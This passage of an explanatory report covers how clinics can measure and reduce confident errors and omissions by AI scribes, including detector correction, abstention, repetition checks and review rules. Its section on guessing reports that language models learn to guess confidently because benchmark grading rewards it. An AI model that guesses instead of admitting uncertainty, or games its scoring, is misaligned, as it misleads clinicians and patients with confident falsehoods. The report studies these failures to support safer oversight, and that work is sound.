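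To allow for clustering, Fox and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew whole consultations at random, with replacement, until they had a new set of the same size, and calculated the rate for that set. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. For the share of notes with a failure, the interval widened only slightly, from 27.6–35.3% to 27.0–35.6%. For the share of possible errors that Claude Opus 5 confirmed under the strict instruction, the interval more than doubled in width, from 7.9–11.1% to 6.0–12.9%, so the 1,295 possible errors gave an estimate about as precise as 270 independent ones would have.

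A clinic can estimate the effect before it starts. If each cluster has m notes and the correlation between notes in the same cluster is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a clinic audits 30 notes from each of 20 doctors and ρ is 0.05. The factor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 600 notes give about as much precision as 245 independent ones. Ten notes from each of 60 doctors would give as much as about 414. It is therefore better to spread the same number of notes over more doctors. When notes cluster by both consultation and doctor, the bootstrap should resample whole doctors. Even then, the interval will be unreliable if there are only a handful of doctors.

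### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Human review is slow, so a clinic may want to run an automatic detector on all its high-confidence notes and count the flags. That count is wrong in two ways, because the detector misses some omissions and flags some good notes. If the true share of notes with an omission is θ, the detector flags a share s of those notes (its sensitivity) and a share f of the others (its false-alarm rate), then the share of all notes that it flags is

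p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on diagnostic tests.

Take the single-call detector described earlier, which Fox and colleagues found to have a sensitivity of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Suppose it flags 60 of 600 high-confidence notes, so p is 0.10. Then

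θ = (0.10 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062) = 0.038 / 0.307 = 0.124

Of the 600 high-confidence notes, about 74 have an omission, a conditional rate of about 12.4%. If those 600 came from 1,000 assessed notes, the HCER for omissions is 0.6 × 12.4%, or about 7.4%.

The sampling error in the 10% is about 2.4 percentage points either way. Dividing that by 0.307 gives a margin of about 8 points either way on the estimate of 12.4%, assuming the detector's figures are exact.

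They aren't exact, since they come from tests on 293 notes with an omission and 112 without. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance that includes this. In the notation used here, with m₁ test notes that have an omission and m₀ that don't, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

With these numbers, the margin grows from 8 points to about 15, and the interval runs from zero to about 27%. After running the detector on 600 notes, the clinic can't be sure that any of them has an omission.

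About 70% of that variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the notes are good and the detector was tested on only 112 good ones. With 1,000 good test notes, the margin would shrink to about 9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of test note to collect more of. Here, it is clearly good notes, although a clinic might instinctively collect more bad ones.

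A bigger danger is that the detector's figures don't apply to the clinic's notes. On the commercial scribes' notes, the same detector had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a false-alarm rate of 44.2%. If the clinic's scribe is like those and the detector flags 300 of 600 notes, the formula with the original test figures gives an omission rate of 143%, which is impossible. With the figures from the commercial scribes' notes, it gives 14%. A smaller mismatch would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

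The clinic therefore has to measure both figures on notes from its own scribe that people have checked. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* reaches the same conclusion for judges of AI agents, because a judge's error rates on one agent can't in general be applied to another. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under some differences between the test notes and the clinic's notes, but only if the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and on the commercial scribes' notes they did not. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the correction to a difference between two sets of model answers and gets an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. It notes that a larger test set would narrow the interval, but that the correction would still assume the figures carry over.

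It is often better to use the detector to decide which notes people should read. Suppose the clinic reviews all 60 flagged notes and a random 100 of the 540 unflagged ones, and reviewers find omissions in 30 of the flagged notes and 5 of the unflagged ones. The estimate for all 600 notes is (30 + 0.05 × 540)/600, or 9.5%, with a margin of about 3.5 points. This estimate doesn't assume anything about the detector's accuracy. The margin for a plain random sample of 160 notes would have been about 3.9 points, so the detector helps a little, but nearly all of the precision comes from the human review.

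### Omissions and confidence in the same study

No published study seems to both count omissions in free-text documents and record how confident the writing model was in each one. The HCER for omissions in clinical notes is therefore unknown for any scribe at any threshold.

The gap exists because researchers usually study confidence and completeness separately. *LoVeC* (2025), which trains models to give confidence scores in long answers, says the main goal of such research is to match confidence to factual accuracy. In medicine, *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that experts often judge generated text for completeness, but only a minority of studies report calibration. Tahermazandarani and colleagues study confidence and missing information together, but the information is missing from the exam question, not from the model's output.

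Shin and colleagues come closest to measuring high-confidence omissions, because they recorded confidence for free-text answers and counted leaving out key details from the radiology report as an omission. The radiologists who checked the scoring had to give the lowest mark to any answer with a clinically significant omission, however professional it sounded. But the study's count of serious errors made with high confidence combines omissions with inventions and misreadings. Each output was also a short answer to one question, so it had much less to leave out than a clinical note.

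For whole documents, the closest work is Bani-Harouni and colleagues' confidence value for an entire report. That value reflects both false and missing findings, so it doesn't give a rate for omissions.

In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models directly how complete their searches were. Each model received the summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey paper and had to search for the remaining passages. It then estimated what share it had found, and the researchers compared this estimate with the true share. Without hints about the gaps, the best models found 42.5% of the passages for Wikipedia (gpt-oss-20b) and 29.2% for the surveys (Gemini 2.0 Flash, since replaced). The models' estimates were biased, and the bias differed from model to model.

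Kim and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how far each model's estimates were from the truth on examples with a known share of missing passages. They used those errors to put a margin around new estimates, wide enough to contain the true share 90% of the time. Researchers could test a scribe in much the same way, using consultations that each have an audited list of facts. The scribe's model would write each note and estimate the share of critical facts it had included, and researchers would then count how many were there. They could also calculate an HCER for omissions from the same notes if the model reported its confidence that no critical fact was missing.

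## How to reduce the errors, and what each remedy costs

A clinic that finds too many high-confidence errors can let the model abstain, compare repeated answers, look for a model whose training discouraged guessing, or have people check more of the notes. All of these help to some extent, but they result in fewer correct answers, require more computing or take more of clinicians' time.

### Letting the model abstain

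In Okutomi's test of GPT-4.1-mini, described earlier, letting the model abstain on vague questions cut errors with a confidence of 0.8 or more from 21.1% to 2.8% of all questions. However, the model then left more than half of the questions unanswered.

Dividing by the answered questions instead shows what a user can expect from the answers that do arrive:

| Instruction to the model | Wrong, share of answers | Wrong at 0.8 or more, share of answers | Confident share of errors |
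| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 36.1% | 21.1% | 58% |
| Abstain if the question is too vague | 25.6% | 6.6% | 26% |
| Criticise the answer first, then answer or abstain | 32.6% | 11.2% | 34% |

Abstaining at random would have left all three columns unchanged, so the model did decline more of the questions it would have got wrong. But the overall error rate fell much less than the rate of confident errors, so most of the drop in confident errors came from lower confidence in the wrong answers that remained. If confidence in the right answers also fell, some of those dropped below 0.8 too, and a clinic that reviews every answer below that threshold would have more to review.

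Permission to abstain reduced correct answers by 32.1 percentage points and high-confidence errors by 18.3 points, a loss of about 1.75 correct answers for each error removed. For self-critique, the ratio was 1.73. Either instruction is worthwhile if a confident error does more than about 1.75 times as much harm as a missing answer. Confident errors in medicine usually do that much more harm, provided that someone is there to supply the missing answer.

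The effect of self-critique varied by subject. Okutomi scored each answer by the squared difference between the outcome and the probability the model gave, counting an abstention as 0.5. The average loss fell by 0.101 on medical epidemiology but rose by 0.064 on technical standards and by 0.049 on literature and media. Each subject had only 35 to 64 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a clinic should still test a self-critique instruction on its own notes before relying on it.

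If a scribe overlooks the woman's reaction to penicillin, permission to abstain doesn't help, because the scribe can abstain only on items it considers. A template with a fixed allergy heading at least makes the model enter something, though someone still has to check a "not documented" entry against the transcript.

### Errors that survive repetition

Asking a model the same question twice can catch a guess, because the answer may change the second time. This fails if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Okutomi calls this possibility "stable miscalibration" and looked for signs of it inside three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size and Qwen2.5-7B).

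The test added a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, then measured how far the model's internal state moved. If confident errors were fragile, the state should move further on questions the model got confidently wrong than on questions it got confidently right. With 40 questions of each kind and 40 rounds of noise per question, Okutomi found no clear difference. The gap was at most 0.13 standard deviations, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

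This is weak evidence, mainly because the labels came from a different model. A question counted as a confident error if GPT-4.1-mini had got it wrong, and Llama may well have been able to answer it correctly. The test found no sign that confident errors are fragile, but that doesn't show they are stable. The self-critical instruction also made all three models less sensitive to the noise, so a steadier internal state doesn't indicate a correct answer either.

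Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on repetition in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked four leading models of late 2025, all since replaced, 4,326 short factual questions. In the version with a check, the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

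| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The error columns are calculated from the published scores. The check was worthwhile because it removed far more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, though it takes three calls to the model instead of one. About a third of the errors remained in the first three models, and about two thirds in Claude Opus 4.5, which declined to answer about a third of the questions even without the check.

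Comparing two answers to the same question doesn't catch an error that appears in both, and users are most likely to believe these errors because the answers agree. Comparing repeated drafts of a clinical note has the same limit, since it can't reveal an allergy that every draft omits.

### Why models learn to guess

The most common way of grading language models gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so a change that makes a model more honest about its uncertainty can appear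 to make it worse.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on the same factual questions. Accuracy was slightly higher for o4-mini than for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Grading explains only some of the errors, because others arise earlier, when the model learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. A model that can write only true statements could also sort them, by checking which statements it assigns high probability to. So a model that can't sort reliably will also write falsehoods. Under the paper's assumptions, the rate of false output is at least about twice the sorting error rate. The clearest case is facts without any pattern, such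 as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This part of the argument matters less for a scribe, because the woman's allergy is in the transcript and the model doesn't have to remember it from training. The argument about grading still applies, because a model that has learned to fill every gap may also fill in an answer that was inaudible on the recording.

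### Penalties for confident errors

The proposed remedy is the scoring rule mentioned earlier, in which the instructions state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers. For a threshold of t, the penalty is

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) For a threshold t, giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer has the same effect and is easier to explain.

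Kalai and colleagues tried this with the same four models. When the instructions stated the scoring, the two-answer check raised every model's score at every penalty, although it had lowered all four scores under ordinary accuracy. Scoring this way would therefore give developers a reason to adopt the check. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

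Small models may not respond to the stated penalty at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The increase came from offering a particular reply, and the number had almost no effect. So if a clinic tells its AI scribe to "abstain unless 95% sure" and sees more abstentions, it can't conclude that the scribe applies a 95% standard. It would need to test several thresholds and see whether the behaviour changes.

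A clinic can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon took each model's own estimate that its answer was right, recalibrated it on questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9 reduced coverage from 46% to 17% and 4%, and raised accuracy from 71% to 82% and 89%. However, the recalibration may not transfer to other questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another, the models did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if they had never answered.

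Training can also teach a model to follow a stated target. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. An earlier effort to do this with varying penalties failed, and He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The usual method rescales each attempt's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight attempts are right and two are wrong, the wrong attempts get a rescaled score of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model has almost no way to learn that one target is stricter than another.

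He and colleagues left out the division. They also shrank all the scores for strict targets as training went on, because a few huge penalties would otherwise have dominated it. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to about 81%. Users can therefore make the model more cautious by raising the target, without setting a separate threshold. But they can't assume its answers will be as accurate as the target, since only about 81% were correct at a target of 0.9.

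Another approach is to score the model's confidence along with its answer. *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for models that answer from retrieved documents, penalises the gap between confidence and correctness, because a reward for correctness alone gives hesitant and confident errors the same score. In the paper's tests, many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8 before training, and the ECE was 0.318.

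These methods all use questions with short answers. For clinical notes, penalising only false statements could make omissions worse, since the easiest way to avoid a false statement about allergies is to leave allergies out. A training score for scribes would have to penalise omitted critical items at least as heavily as invented ones.

### Showing clinicians where to look

Whatever the developer does, someone at the clinic still has to find the errors that remain. CARE, the checking layer by Bedi and colleagues, directs the reader to passages of the source that the summary may have missed. It works in four steps:

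1. **Label some documents.** GPT-5 marks each source sentence as important or not, using a summary written by a person as a guide, and as covered by the AI summary or not. An important sentence that is not covered counts as an omission.
2. **Score every sentence.** A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates each source sentence five times for importance (1, 0.5 or 0) and five times for absence from the summary. CARE averages each set of ratings.
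3. **Choose two thresholds together.** A sentence needs a high enough score on both scales. Starting with the most permissive pair of thresholds, CARE tests stricter and stricter pairs on the labelled documents until one fails to meet the safety target. Of the pairs that passed, it keeps the one that gives people the least to read.
4. **Surface the sentences that pass.** The clinician sees them highlighted in the source.

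Suppose the note omits what the woman said about penicillin. If four of the five importance ratings for her sentence are 1 and the fifth is 0.5, the average is 0.9. If all five absence ratings are 1, the sentence passes thresholds of, say, 0.6 and 0.5. Her remark about parking is also missing from the note, but it would fail on importance.

Choosing the thresholds one at a time doesn't work. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an absence threshold without retesting, CARE failed to surface 18.8–49.8% of omissions, depending on the collection, against a target of 15%.

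CARE guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the share of a document's omissions it leaves unsurfaced averages at most 15%. The average includes documents without omissions, which count as zero, and individual documents can exceed 15%. In the long documents, CARE left at least one omission unsurfaced 56–94% of the time. The guarantee gives a missing allergy no more weight than any other important sentence. It also assumes that new documents resemble the labelled ones, and it covers omissions as labelled by GPT-5. When two clinicians relabelled 15 short consultations, the unsurfaced share was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the 15% target.

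The amount of reading depends heavily on the type of document:

| Source | Sentences per document | Labelled as omissions | Surfaced for review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 9.3% | 26.4% |
| Short consultations (ACI-Bench) | 52.0 | 11.4% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 115.3 | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 43.5% | 72.2% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 358.5 | 61.0% | 65.7% |

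For a consultation, a clinician has to read about 15 sentences instead of 52, which is a useful reduction, and roughly a third of those 15 are omissions by GPT-5's labels. For a discharge summary, the clinician has to read about 236 sentences, which is too many for a targeted review. The second column suggests that false alarms are not the main reason the list is so long. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences as omissions, so any method that finds most of them has to show most of the source. A summary a tenth as long as its source must leave out a great deal, so labelling only missing critical facts as omissions would probably shorten the reading much more than a better detector would.

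### Did it help clinicians?

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians do 75 reviews, 38 without CARE and 37 with it. The clinicians highlighted important content missing from a summary and then edited the summary. The share of labelled omissions that came to their attention was 50.4% without CARE and 79.0% with it, and the average review took about the same time (11.4 minutes without CARE and 11.3 with it).

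The higher figure includes every omission that CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.08). CARE's flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions, well below the 89–90% they covered in the main tests on the same two collections. Clinicians did not score the edited summaries, and an automatic check found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE. So the study shows that clinicians can see more omissions in the same time with CARE, but not yet that the final documents have fewer.

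Without CARE, clinicians still missed half of the omissions even with the source in front of them, so a full review can't be relied on to catch everything. Few clinics could also spare 11 minutes for every note.

### Letting software correct or reroute the note

Fatehi and colleagues, of the healthcare company Optum, had an automatic checker return faulty notes to the small model that wrote them. Before any revision, 26.8% of 250 notes passed the check. After up to five rounds, 83.2% passed, and critical invented statements had fallen from 26 to 6. Each round took well over a minute. In another version, 62 notes still failed after three rounds with the small model. The system sent those to GPT-4.1, after which 249 of the 250 notes passed.

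Automatic revision takes little effort and removes errors that the checker can detect. But the same checker guided the revisions and measured their success, and its rule allows a note to pass with a critical omission. An accepted note may be more dangerous than a rejected one if the clinician reads it less carefully, so automatic revision can come before a person's review but shouldn't replace it. It would be more useful for fixing omissions if the checker assessed each listed fact separately.

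### What NHS England asks for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* already rules out filing unreviewed notes, because it tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output before any further action. The law firm Ashfords dates the guidance's second version to March 2026 in *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026). The guidance lists missing critical information as a clinical hazard and warns about automation bias. It calls for ongoing audits of the notes, and says organisations should collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and plan to retrain staff when an update or new function requires it.

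It leaves organisations to define their own measures of accuracy, so a clinic can satisfy it with a weak audit. An instruction to approve every note also does little to prevent omissions if approval means reading the draft and clicking a button. The approach below is one way to fill in the details.

Whether scribes count as medical devices is less settled. Under the March guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be one. But NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* describes new guidance that exempts some products from device regulation if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A clinic should check whether device rules apply to its product, and it has more reason to run its own audit if they don't. NHS England plans to publish more guidance on scribes through 2026 and 2027.

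### A rule for review

Someone has to approve every note, so the practical choice is how thoroughly to check each one. In a full review, the clinician compares the whole note with the whole transcript, looking for unsupported statements and missing facts. In a targeted review, the clinician reads the note, confirms a short list of critical items against the transcript, and checks any passages the software has flagged.

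| Type of note | Review |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence below τ | Full |
| A flag for a missing critical fact, or poor audio | Full |
| A document that others will act on without the source, such as a discharge summary or court report | Full |
| A random sample of all notes | Full, by someone who can't see the confidence score |
| All other notes | Targeted |

The critical items should include allergies, medication changes, the main diagnosis with its level of certainty, and follow-up instructions. The note that doesn't mention the woman's allergy status might have a confidence of 0.95 and no flags, so it would get only a targeted review. That should still be enough to catch the omission, because the clinician has to confirm her allergy status and can't do so from that note.

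If a clinic's scribe provides no confidence score, the clinic has to sort its notes by the other rows and can measure only the overall error rate, not the HCER.

Suppose a clinic writes 1,000 notes a month, of which 150 need a full review at 11 minutes each and the other 850 need a targeted review at two minutes each. Reviewing them takes 3,350 minutes, or about 56 hours, while fully reviewing every note would take about 183 hours. The 11 minutes come from the CARE study and the other figures are invented, so a clinic should time its own reviews. It should also audit a sample of signed notes to measure how many errors reviewers miss, because the HCER of the drafts only shows how much work the scribe leaves for them.

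Changing the model makes the old measurements unreliable, including the threshold. Training made Mistral Nemo's outputs above the same cutoff more accurate, but another update could make them less accurate. After an update to the model, the prompt or the note template, the clinic should give every note at least a targeted review and stop using confidence scores to skip full reviews until it has new measurements.

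As a quick first check, the clinic can keep about 60 recorded consultations with audited fact lists and run them through each new version of the scribe. The recordings should include patients with allergies, doctors who change their minds and unintelligible answers. Even if the new version makes no critical omissions, the true rate of such omissions could be as high as about 5%, and that limit holds only for similar consultations. The check can reveal a serious fault but can't show that the scribe is safe. The clinic needs about 430 new notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. A small clinic could collect that many only by pooling its audit with others.

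A vendor can replace the model while keeping the product's name, so the clinic may not know about the change. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change to the model or its instructions, and the clinic should rerun its 60 consultations every month even if it receives no notice.
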